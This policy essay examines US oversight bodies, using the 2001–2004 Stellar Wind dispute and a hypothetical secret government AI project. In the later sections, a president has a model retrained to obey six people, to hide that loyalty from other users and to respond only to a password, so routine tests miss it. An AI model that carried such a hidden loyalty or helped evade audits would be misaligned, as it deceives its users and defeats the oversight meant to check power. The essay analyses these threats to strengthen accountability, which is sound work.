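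The public record does not show whether the oversight board has had any members in 2025 and 2026, who they are, or whether the board is reading the agencies' reports. The Office of Government Ethics' *Annual Questionnaire* (2026) lists an ethics questionnaire for the advisory board covering 2025, which suggests that the parent office is running. But the parent board can have a chair while the oversight board is empty, as happened in Bush's first two years. The lack of public information does not prove that the oversight board is empty either, because the Obama White House had not disclosed the board's membership by January 2011. The executive order does not require a president to name the members or to tell Congress when there are none.

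## Government lawyers and the secret surveillance program of 2001 to 2004

George W. Bush approved a secret surveillance program in October 2001, while the Intelligence Oversight Board had no members. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program as legal. Bush renewed it anyway, and the department's leaders and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. Within a week Bush agreed to drop one part of the program and narrow another, but the rest continued.

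In 2008, Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to investigate. Five of them published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), and The New York Times later sued and obtained redacted versions of the classified volumes. The most revealing is the *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General under Glenn Fine. Several central figures declined to be interviewed or did not respond, and a White House lawyer advised another not to answer some questions. The Justice Department's side of the dispute is therefore much better documented than the White House's.

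### A program outside the surveillance law

Soon after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. NSA director Michael Hayden replied that it could not under its existing authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required an order from a special court to intercept communications on a wire inside the United States. According to a draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency waited four to six weeks on average between requesting an order and receiving data, and feared that terrorists would change their phone numbers in the meantime.

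David Addington, Cheney's counsel, drafted an authorization that bypassed the court. Hayden advised him on the technology, but no other NSA official took part, not even the agency's general counsel. Bush signed the document on October 4, 2001. It let the NSA collect the content of phone calls and internet messages if one party had a suspected link to terrorism. It also covered metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, for a much wider range of communications. The program's code name was Stellar Wind.

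Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the authorization on the day he first learned of the program. The NSA's general counsel told Hayden the next day that he thought it was legal, but his office did not formally record its reasoning.

Bush renewed the program about every 45 days. For each renewal, the CIA, and later other intelligence offices, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. The first analysts did not know what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph recommending that the president authorize the surveillance. That paragraph originally came from a senior White House official. If the case for renewal looked weak, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more evidence of a threat. Staff came to call the assessments "scary memos." No intelligence director refused to sign one. The renewals did little to test whether the program was still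 needed, but they set a deadline that became important in 2004.

### One lawyer's opinion

Ashcroft relied on John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. Yoo's first opinion on the program itself was dated November 2, 2001, four weeks after Bush authorized it. He argued that the surveillance act could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches to protect national security.

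Yoo's opinion had serious gaps. He did not mention a section of the act that allows 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. He left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between the president and Congress. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinion did not cover everything the agency was doing.

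The Office of Legal Counsel normally shows its drafts to the agencies concerned and has a second deputy review them, but nobody reviewed Yoo's work. Jay Bybee, who ran the office for most of this period, did not know that the program existed. Until Yoo left in May 2003, the White House had given only two other Justice Department officials outside the FBI access to the program: Ashcroft and James Baker, who handled applications to the surveillance court. Baker apparently got access only because he had come across signs of the program by accident.

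Bush personally decided which lawyers could know about the program. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, defended the limit as necessary for national security and said that adding lawyers was less useful than adding operational staff, since all lawyers "have opinions." The Justice Department's inspector general found this shortsighted. Hundreds of operational staff already knew about the program, so telling a few more lawyers would hardly have endangered it.

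The White House also kept Yoo's opinions from the NSA, which was carrying out the program. Robert Deitz, the NSA's general counsel, asked Addington for a copy a few weeks after the program began. Addington refused but read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. Another senior NSA lawyer felt no need to see the opinions, because his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable with it." Yoo apparently never checked his analysis with the NSA. Each set of lawyers gave the other confidence, but nobody had compared the legal argument with what the NSA was doing.

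The NSA's inspector general learned of the program only in August 2002, ten months after it began. Bush may have waited because he did not want to tell an acting inspector general, but this does not explain the last four months. Joel Brenner had taken the post in April, as the national security blog emptywheel pointed out in *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*.

Brenner's office issued 12 reports on the program and related activities between 2003 and 2008. It tested samples of the files that justified individual targets and found no intentional misuse. But this work mainly showed whether NSA staff were following the president's authorization. Brenner needed the legal opinions to judge whether the authorization itself was lawful, and he asked Addington for them in December 2003.

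Jack Goldsmith, by then the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, recalled that Addington angrily made clear that Brenner would not get Yoo's legal opinions. A timeline by the NSA Office of the Inspector General gives a milder version, in which Addington told Brenner that the request should come from Hayden. Goldsmith called the secrecy "shocking" and thought NSA lawyers might have caught Yoo's mistakes early if they had been allowed to read his work.

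### New lawyers, new doubts

The program's legal basis came under scrutiny largely because Yoo left. His replacement, Patrick Philbin, studied how the NSA ran the program and decided he could not rely on Yoo's opinions. When Goldsmith joined the department in October 2003, Philbin had to persuade Addington to give him access to the program. Goldsmith's first briefing, on November 17, took about five minutes. He told Philbin afterward, "That doesn't seem so bad," but three weeks later he had changed his mind.

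In December Goldsmith and Philbin warned Gonzales and Addington that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. The White House promised to stop it if the problems proved serious enough. Meanwhile, Ashcroft, who had already certified the program about 20 times, kept doing so on Goldsmith's advice, because Goldsmith had found flaws in Yoo's reasoning but had not yet concluded that the program was illegal. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, gained access to the program in February 2004, after weeks of resistance from the White House.

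Comey later described two standards for this kind of advice. If the government is considering an action, its lawyers look for the best reading of the law. If the action is already under way, they ask only whether reasonable arguments support it. Goldsmith and Philbin used the second, more lenient standard, which favors programs that start before anyone has reviewed them properly. Even so, the two men could not justify everything the NSA was doing.

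### March 2004

The current authorization was due to expire on Thursday, March 11. On March 4 Comey explained the problems to Ashcroft over lunch, using salt and pepper shakers and a knife to represent the parts of the program. Ashcroft told him to "just fix it." Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe pancreatitis and went to the hospital, and Comey took over his powers.

On March 5 Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program." Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions, compared them with the NSA's activities and concluded that the opinions did not cover the program. On March 6 they told Gonzales and Addington that some activities had to stop. The White House rejected this the next day.

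On March 9 Gonzales asked Goldsmith to support a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused. At a noon meeting without the Justice Department's lawyers, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department's "blessing." Robert Mueller, the FBI director, answered, "I could have a problem with that." That afternoon Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. Comey said he was willing to accept that the program was valuable but could not certify all of it.

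On March 10 Cheney and other officials briefed eight leaders of Congress without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the program should continue. Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, three of the Democrats present, denied that they had agreed.

That evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to Ashcroft's hospital room with the new authorization. Comey heard they were coming and had his driver rush him there with emergency lights on. Mueller told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room. Gonzales and Card arrived at 7:35. Ashcroft, who was weak and on morphine, raised his head, described his objections and refused to sign. In any case, he said, "I'm not the Attorney General," and pointed to Comey. The visitors left after five minutes. Gonzales later said he had wanted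 Ashcroft to know what the congressional leaders thought and would not have sought a signature from someone unfit to sign.

Bush renewed the program on March 11, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The new text stated that the president's power as commander in chief overrode the surveillance act. It also contained a paragraph, found in no other authorization, on the president's ultimate responsibility to interpret the law for the executive branch. Hayden agreed to continue the program, citing the support of the congressional leaders, the department's earlier approvals and the advice of the NSA's own lawyers.

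Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Comey believed that Ashcroft and several senior colleagues would leave too. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, Mueller wrote by hand that he would withdraw the FBI from the program and would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to stay in it without further legal advice.

Later that morning Bush spoke to Comey alone and complained that he was hearing of the problems at the last minute. Comey replied that the president's staff had known for weeks, and he warned Bush that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then saw Mueller, who told him that a presidential order alone could not satisfy the FBI's duty to act legally. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey and others to resolve the legal concerns.

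The dispute lasted a few more days. On March 16, Comey advised in writing that some activities should stop immediately. Gonzales replied that the president had "addressed definitively for the Executive Branch" what the law meant, and told the department to comply. Gonzales also asked Mueller that day whether he would resign if Bush went ahead, and Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. On March 17, Bush decided to make the changes.

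### Why Bush gave way

On March 12 Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including an acting attorney general, and Comey let the FBI keep cooperating with the NSA. None of the lawyers claimed a power to stop the program, and no law required the attorney general's signature. Comey's refusal to sign still mattered because the White House had wanted the signature to reassure the NSA and the private companies that helped with the surveillance. Gonzales said it would also be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

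The threat to resign probably mattered most. Gonzales denied that it was the reason for Bush's decision but cited executive privilege and would not elaborate. The Justice Department's inspector general thought it was a significant factor, and the timing supports this. Minutes after learning that Mueller might leave, Bush told him to find a solution. Losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI together, in an election year, would have raised questions that the White House could not answer without exposing the program. Goldsmith worried about this. Bush also could not easily dismiss the lawyers as political enemies, since his own administration had appointed them.

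Bush could overrule his lawyers, but he also faced pressure from a judge, whom he could not order to sign warrants. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who led the surveillance court, knew about the program and learned on March 14 that Bush had renewed it without the Justice Department's certification. She intended to bar any information derived from it, even indirectly, from applications to her court. According to a Justice Department memo, this would have "virtually crippled" applications in counterterrorism cases.

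The check also depended on luck. If Yoo had stayed, or if Addington had denied Goldsmith access to the program, perhaps nobody with access would have objected. It depended on Bush too, because a president who did not mind losing his attorney general could have accepted the resignations and appointed someone willing to sign. Baker considered resigning but stayed, partly because he feared what would happen if the White House accepted mass resignations and changed nothing.

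Other cases show how much the effect of a resignation depends on the president and the public. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired Cox, but the public outcry forced Richard Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, and several other prosecutors resigned rather than drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. The Justice Department found another lawyer to sign the request to dismiss it, and the case ended. These disputes were public from the start, but an official who resigns over a classified program may be legally barred from explaining why, so a single resignation may look like an ordinary career move.

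### What continued

Bush ordered the NSA to stop collecting internet metadata in bulk and to block access to what it already had. The agency did so on March 26, according to its inspector general's draft report, quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). The government immediately began looking for another legal basis for the collection. On July 14 the surveillance court approved it under a different part of the surveillance act, so the interruption lasted less than four months.

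Bush also limited the interception of content to al-Qaeda, its affiliates and other groups that he determined were in armed conflict with the United States. Earlier authorizations had covered international terrorism more broadly, and the NSA had used the program against Iraq's intelligence service around the time of the 2003 invasion. That use ended in March 2004.

The NSA kept intercepting international calls and messages without court orders and collecting phone records in bulk. Ashcroft, back at work, certified the narrower program on May 5, and Goldsmith completed a 108-page opinion defending it the next day. He argued that Congress had allowed such surveillance when it authorized force against al-Qaeda in September 2001. As a fallback, he argued that the surveillance act would be unconstitutional if it stopped a president from monitoring an enemy in wartime. This was close to Yoo's conclusion,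 but Goldsmith had better facts and took much more care.

The public learned of the warrantless interceptions from The New York Times in December 2005. The last presidential authorization expired in February 2007, by which time the surveillance court had taken over supervision. The bulk collection of phone records, which the Privacy Board later condemned, continued under the court's orders until 2015. In 2008 Congress gave the government wider authority to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged.

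The program's benefits are hard to measure. Hayden considered it successful, but Fine's office concluded that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Secrecy also made it less useful, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, and intelligence officials later struggled to name specific attacks it had prevented.

### How legal advice restrains and licenses

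An agency's general counsel who disagrees with a binding opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can ask the office to reconsider, or take the dispute to the attorney general or the president. The agency may not follow its own reading of the law instead. This rule prevents two departments from applying the same law in different ways. It also lets a few lawyers block an illegal plan throughout the government.

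A favorable opinion likewise allows every agency to go ahead. It protects the people who do, because the Justice Department is very unlikely to prosecute conduct that it declared lawful. Such opinions also helped officials resist inspectors general in the disputes over the FBI's records and the Ukraine complaint.

Secrecy increases the risk of a bad opinion. Lawyers who expect a judge or an opponent to read their work have a reason to be careful. Daniel Levin, who was later the office's acting head, told investigators that it is hard to refuse the White House during a security threat and easier to "cut some corners" if an opinion will stay secret.

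### Executive Order 14215

In February 2025 Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which turned the position Gonzales had taken in his letter to Comey into a general rule. The president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law are now "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." No employee may present a conflicting view "as the position of the United States" without permission. The order also covers independent commissions, which had often made their own legal judgments.

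The case for the order is fairly strong. The government should not argue for different meanings of the same law in different courts. Someone has to settle disagreements, and the president is elected, unlike an agency's general counsel. Bush made a similar point in 2008 about needing one final interpreter, and Goldsmith relied on the same principle in 2004, even as he threatened to resign. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since strengthened the president's claim to control the commissions. The order does not stop lawyers from giving unwelcome advice in private, and courts can still reject the president's reading.

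The main objection to the order is that it makes the president's view decisive even if nobody has tested it. For a formal opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, someone must at least write down the reasoning, and colleagues normally check it. The order requires neither for the president's own view. Courts provide little protection in a secret program because the people it affects usually do not know they have a reason to sue. An agency lawyer who thinks such a program is illegal may say so and may resign, but cannot make that view the agency's position.

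### Military lawyers

Each military service has a judge advocate general, a senior officer who heads the uniformed lawyers who advise commanders on matters such as targets and the treatment of prisoners. In early 2003 the services' top lawyers objected in writing to harsh interrogation methods that the Office of Legal Counsel had defended, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders largely overruled them. The next year Congress barred Defense Department officials from interfering with the top lawyers' independent legal advice, but it did not protect those lawyers from removal.

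On February 21, 2025, three days after Trump signed Executive Order 14215, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks." A defense secretary may reasonably want advisers he trusts, and an overcautious lawyer can get soldiers killed. But Hegseth did not publicly identify any bad advice from the dismissed officers, so other military lawyers could easily conclude that saying no was dangerous.

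### Contested opinions of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the military began killing people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs from Latin America. The Washington Post reported that a classified opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel defended the strikes as part of an armed conflict with drug cartels and concluded that the personnel involved should not face prosecution. Many specialists in the law of war denied that smuggling amounts to armed conflict. The administration answered that the cartels were violent organizations whose drugs killed Americans.

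NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had doubted the plan's legality before the first strike. More senior officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. He had done what a military lawyer is supposed to do, but his objection didn't stop the strikes, and the public learned of it too late to affect the decision to begin them.

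Another opinion, dated December 23, 2025, supported sending American forces into Venezuela to seize its president, Nicolás Maduro, without a vote in Congress. The office reasoned that the expected operation would be too limited to count as a war under the Constitution. Presidents of both parties have used similar reasoning for short military operations, and publishing the plan in advance would have endangered the troops. The Justice Department released a redacted version of the opinion in January 2026, after the raid. Critics could then challenge the reasoning, but it was too late for Congress to vote on the operation beforehand.

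## How these offices would fare inside a government AI project

George W. Bush backed down in March 2004 partly because he could not easily do without the officials who were threatening to resign. A government AI project is a federal program, wholly or partly secret, to build or operate the most capable AI systems. Such a project might depend on far fewer people, and its systems could also take over work from officials who might otherwise refuse an order or report it.

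### Federal AI in December 2026

The public record shows no secret federal project to train the most capable models. The government mostly buys models from companies and adapts them. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting." *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that these prototypes became the basis for tools on the military's classified networks. The Intercept had to sue for the contracts, and many of the 400-odd pages it received are heavily redacted.

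About 3 million military and civilian workers can also use versions of ChatGPT and Grok through a platform called GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). These tools are no more advanced than what the public can buy. One official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home equaled four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

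Civilian departments have their own programs. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of companies' top models. In June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump had also explored taking government stakes in AI companies.

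In October 2026 Trump put AI policy under a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system through which AI companies warn the government of hacks and other failures.

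Clayton is both director of national intelligence and the official who coordinates AI policy. As director, he can halt an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general, and agencies must send him a copy of every report they make to the Intelligence Oversight Board. A complaint about AI in an intelligence agency could therefore reach him before it reached anyone independent of him.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can rival traditional government oversight, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. That may work for a commercial product, but it would do little for a secret project, since the company could not tell its investors what was wrong.

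A centralized secret project would also remove some protections that now exist by accident. Several companies compete to supply the government, and millions of people use models closely related to the ones it buys, so outsiders may notice strange behavior. In a single project, one chain of command would control one model inside one secrecy compartment. Michael has called the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake, though he was worried about falling behind, not abuse.

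### How a president could use such a project

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, gave the fullest account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that seizing power has always required many helpers. Soldiers must obey and officials must keep the government running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would make them unnecessary.

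A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a system, which might pass it on to the systems it helps build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the systems best at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Whoever commanded a government AI project could try all three, because the same person would decide whom the model obeys, who may inspect it and who may use it.

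In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) raises a similar worry, based on constitutional law. He expects AI to concentrate power in the presidency in five ways. An abstract of the paper from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists emergency powers to handle AI crises, near-perfect automated law enforcement, AI-driven propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. The fifth is that a president might finally gain the complete control of the executive branch described in unitary executive theory.

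In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein and Jack Goldsmith, the lawyer who challenged Bush's surveillance program, discussed this last possibility, with AI as a presidential "oracle" for the agencies. Thousands of officials now decide small questions based on their own understanding of what the president wants and what the law allows. They would have much less room to delay or object if they had to follow an AI system trained on the president's wishes.

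Rozenshtein wrote that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional," a line that DiNapoli (2026) quoted in a reply. The dispute of 2004 mostly supports him, since Bush could overrule his lawyers but could not easily replace them all. But legal limits have mattered too. Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because a court protected her. Supporters of the unitary executive theory can also answer that stalling by officials was never a legitimate check, because voters had chosen the president's policies, not the officials'.

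The danger is still partly speculative, since nobody has yet replaced an army or a police force with AI. But a president could abuse an AI project without going that far, for example by using it to search government files for damaging information about opponents or to break into their computers before an election.

The military has already sought models that refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026) reports that a contract document from early 2026 called for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. The request had a plausible innocent purpose, because soldiers cannot rely on a tool that refuses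 lawful orders, and it fell far short of demanding that a model obey particular people. But the conflicting accounts show how hard it is for outsiders to learn even the basic terms on which the government uses a model.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the question of who decides what is lawful. The company wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful purposes," declared the company a supply chain risk and, by September 2026, had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other suppliers, according to Vincent. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Under Executive Order 14215, the president and the attorney general decide what the law means for everyone in the executive branch, so the phrase "all lawful purposes" restrains a president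 only as far as he or a court allows.

### A secret order, from day 0 to day 60

Suppose the Defense Department runs a single government AI project in a secrecy compartment, using a contractor's engineers. On day 0 the president signs a one-page order requiring the next version of the model to obey the president and five named White House aides ahead of everyone else. The model must never refuse them and must hide this arrangement from other users. The president's stated reason is that a spy or a rebellious officer might otherwise take control of the model.

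In this scenario, the watchdogs are as they stood in December 2026, and the president is willing to fire people but not to arrest them. The dates below are invented, but the intervals set by statute are real.

On day 0, eight people know about the order: the six, the secretary of defense and the project's director. None of them tells a watchdog, and the White House has no inspector general who might come across the document. On day 2, the director picks a dozen engineers to retrain the model.

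The department's general counsel learns of the order on day 4, because the contractor wants written assurance that it is legal. She has no obvious statute to cite, since Congress has written few rules on whom a government model should obey, but she thinks the order could help the six break many other laws. On day 6 she refuses to sign the letter. Of the four offices, hers has the best chance of stopping the order, because the engineers are waiting for that letter.

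On day 7 the White House sends her the president's own legal conclusion, which binds her. On day 8 he dismisses her, and her deputy signs instead. She has delayed the project by four days. If the deputy and several others had refused too, the president might have backed down, as Bush did. She has no duty to inform Congress and could face prosecution for discussing the order in public, though she can complain to the inspector general. A more careful White House might have kept her out by having the Office of Legal Counsel reassure the contractor, much as Bush's aides kept the legal opinions on his surveillance program from the National Security Agency's lawyers.

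On day 10 one of the engineers complains to the department's inspector general. Nobody in the inspector general's office has clearance for the compartment, so he asks for a briefing and for the order, the training data and the model. The project's managers reply that they are reviewing his request. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, was still waiting for one such briefing about six months after his request stalled, so this inspector general may well see nothing by day 60.

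The inspector general can act before he has seen everything. On day 12 he sends the secretary a seven-day letter, which the secretary must forward to Congress by day 19. The secretary calls the White House instead. On day 13, three days after the complaint, the president fires the inspector general by email, effective immediately, and the department cuts off his phone and computer. By then, Congress knows of the complaint only if he has already contacted a committee. He could at least have told the members that a complaint existed, as Michael Atkinson did in 2019.

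A more cautious inspector general would keep his job longer but warn Congress later. If he reports the refusal of records to the secretary on day 18 and is still waiting 30 days later, on day 48, he must notify Congress. If the secretary uses his national security power to formally stop the inquiry on day 20, the inspector general has until day 50 to report this to Congress. The secretary then has until day 80 to give his reasons.

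The dismissal on day 13 is illegal unless the notice requirement is unconstitutional. A president who followed the requirement would have to wait until day 43 to dismiss the inspector general, or put him on leave by claiming that his presence threatened "legitimate Government interests". By law, the inspector general's deputy takes over and has 15 days, until day 28, to report to Congress on the office's work. A single line in that report could be how Congress first learns of a complaint from a classified project. But a president who has ignored one part of the statute might also ignore the part that puts the deputy in charge.

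On day 20 the department installs the new version of the model on its classified networks.

The Intelligence Oversight Board might receive a report around day 30, but it probably never will. Someone in the project must first decide that the order is an intelligence activity and may be unlawful, after the president has told them it is lawful. If the board has members and they take the report seriously, they must tell the president, who wrote the order. They could refer a suspected crime to the attorney general, whom the president can fire, and they have no duty to inform Congress.

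The Privacy Board learns nothing by day 60. It has one member and cannot open an inquiry, and its authority covers only efforts against terrorism. Even a full board would probably be too slow. In 2013 and 2014 it took about seven months to report on the bulk collection of phone records, after newspapers had revealed the program.

By day 60, the model has been obeying the six for 40 days. The general counsel and the inspector general have been replaced. One or two congressional committees may know that somebody complained, but the president controls whether the details are classified. The fired inspector general may have sued, but in the 2025 case the judge ruled almost eight months after the firings and did not reinstate anyone.

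| Office | Learns of the order? | Gains access? | Can stop it? | Tells Congress? | How soon can the president replace its head or members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel | Around day 4, if someone needs legal approval | To the order, but perhaps not to the model | Can delay it for a few days, longer if others also refuse | No duty to | The same day |
| Inspector general | Around day 10, if an employee complains | Probably not by day 60 | No | By day 19 if the secretary forwards the letter; otherwise perhaps around day 50 | After 30 days by law; the same day in practice |
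| Intelligence Oversight Board | Probably not | Only if it learns what to ask for and the agency complies | No | No duty to | The same day |
| Privacy Board | No | No, because it lacks a quorum | No | It has nothing to report | The same day in practice, though courts are still considering whether this is legal |

The project's location would change some of these dates. At the CIA, the inspector general alone would decide whether the engineer's complaint was an "urgent concern." The inspector general would have 14 days to decide and the director seven days to forward the complaint, so Congress should receive it by day 31. At the Commerce Department, the secretary could not lawfully stop an audit. If the president ran the project from the White House, the engineer would have no inspector general to complain to.

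The hypothetical assumes that only one engineer complains. A dozen engineers who refused together would probably do more than all four offices, because a single national project would have no rival supplier ready to replace them. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it could turn to several other companies, and even then the change took months.

### What AI changes

The engineers' power to refuse may not last. If the model can write its own training examples and code, the project's director may need only two engineers to do the work of twelve. Inspectors general usually learn about closed programs from employees, so the inspector general would then have fewer possible sources. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later, whoever is president. An agency that replaces an analyst with AI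 also loses someone who might have gone to the inspector general.

A well-trained model could refuse to help with a crime, or warn someone. It might be a better safeguard than a frightened employee, because it has no career or family to protect. But the hypothetical order removes this safeguard first, and the people giving the order control the model's training. The project would still need guards, electricians and technicians, but they could keep a data center running for years without learning whom the model obeys.

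AI also leaves less time for an inquiry to make a difference. Suppose the six ran 10,000 copies of the model, and each did as much work per day as one person. In the 30 days that an inspector general waits before notifying Congress about missing records, the copies would do as much work as one office worker does in about 1,200 years. They might read every file the government holds on members of Congress, or look for weaknesses in newspapers' computers. An inspector general's investigation of Pete Hegseth's messages about Yemen covered a few conversations on one app and took about eight months.

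Speed helps less with tasks that depend on other people. A president still needs soldiers to occupy a building, judges to accept his arguments and local officials to count votes in his favor. An audit that takes months could therefore matter if the six moved slowly or needed public support, but it would come too late to prevent data theft or a cyberattack.

The evidence is also harder to interpret. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box." *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name, describes the first box as the secrecy surrounding national security and the second as AI whose workings people cannot fully understand, including the officials who use it.

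A model is a file containing a vast number of numerical values, and an inspector can't tell whom it obeys by reading them. Testers can give the model instructions and watch what it does, but if the engineers trained it to obey the six only after receiving a secret password, ordinary tests may show nothing unusual. Methods for looking inside models are imperfect, and an office built to audit grants and contracts is unlikely to have many people who can use them.

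A Lawfare review of Deeks's book summarized her conclusion that Congress, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general will find it increasingly hard to check classified uses of AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she still wrote that it will be "crucial" to rely on them and on whistleblowers, as well as on newer kinds of checks, and that no single answer will be enough. Her advice is reasonable if those officials stay in their jobs. In the hypothetical, the president removes the two officials who learn of the order before they can study the model, so it hardly matters how opaque the model is.

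### What might help the watchdogs

An auditor may be able to discover the order without understanding the model. To carry it out, engineers must write training examples in which the model obeys the six, someone must approve the change, and the department must install the new version. These steps can leave records that an ordinary investigator could read. Even if the people involved avoid writing down their plans, they must give a computer instructions to retrain the model.

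Complete logs would preserve this evidence by recording who changed the model, what data the engineers used, what instructions each user gave and whether anyone later altered the logs. With them, the inspector general could check the engineer's story in a day or two.

The project's managers could defeat this by showing him only a selection, the risk Cuffari saw in Homeland Security's database extracts. The six could also give their instructions through a separate system that keeps no logs. DiNapoli warned that a model centered on the Oval Office could change how the government keeps its records, and an unlogged system would be one such change.

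AI tools could help make up for the staff that many inspectors general's offices have lost since 2024, because a good model can read far more text than the people who left. It could compare millions of log entries with the list of approved changes, or test the project's model with many more instructions than a human team could write. This would help most if the model's loyalty often showed in its behavior. If the loyalty showed only in response to a secret password, the auditors would still need the training records unless they happened to guess the password.

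If the auditors used the project's own model to examine evidence, they might be relying on a system that was itself under investigation. A model from another company, or one trained before day 0, would be safer. The auditors' tools might also be worse than the project's. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users could not build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Better tools would not have changed the hypothetical much, because logs and AI can speed up an audit only after someone gives the auditor access. The inspector general spent his three days waiting for that permission and lost his job before he had any records to read.

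### The danger of an unelected guardian

Supporters of presidential control can argue that AI's power is a reason not to strengthen watchdogs. If a model is powerful enough to let six people take over the government, an official who can veto its use also holds enormous power. Voters did not choose that official and cannot remove them. The official might demand concessions from the president for approving the model's use, favor one party or, in the worst case, seize power themselves.

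The fixed term, access to secrets and loyal staff that protect an honest watchdog's independence would also make a partisan or incompetent one harder to stop. The council that handles complaints against inspectors general already takes years to finish some investigations.

A veto could also be dangerous in an emergency. If a hostile country's AI systems attacked the power grid, the president might have only minutes to respond, and many people could die if a guardian hesitated. Presidents already command nuclear weapons without needing an inspector general's approval. The public accepts this partly because someone has to decide, and the country elected the president.

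From this point of view, even the hypothetical order looks less sinister. Someone sets the rules for every model, and if the president does not, an unelected company or group of career officials will. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's conditions for a similar reason. It did not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions the military could carry out. Civilian control of the armed forces means little if the elected commander in chief cannot rely on the military's most important tools.

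The Constitution provides other ways to deal with a president who abuses such a tool. Congress can refuse to fund the project, pass a law on whose instructions the model must follow, or impeach him. Courts can block illegal acts, and voters can elect someone else. Congress, the courts and voters all have a better claim to overrule a president than an auditor does.

These are strong arguments against giving one official a veto. They are much weaker against an official who can only investigate and report, because Congress then makes the decision. None of the four offices has a legal veto over the president. The general counsel comes closest, and in the hypothetical her effective veto lasted two days. A president can still object that every additional person who sees the project is another target for foreign spies, which is a good reason to limit the number of auditors but not to have none.

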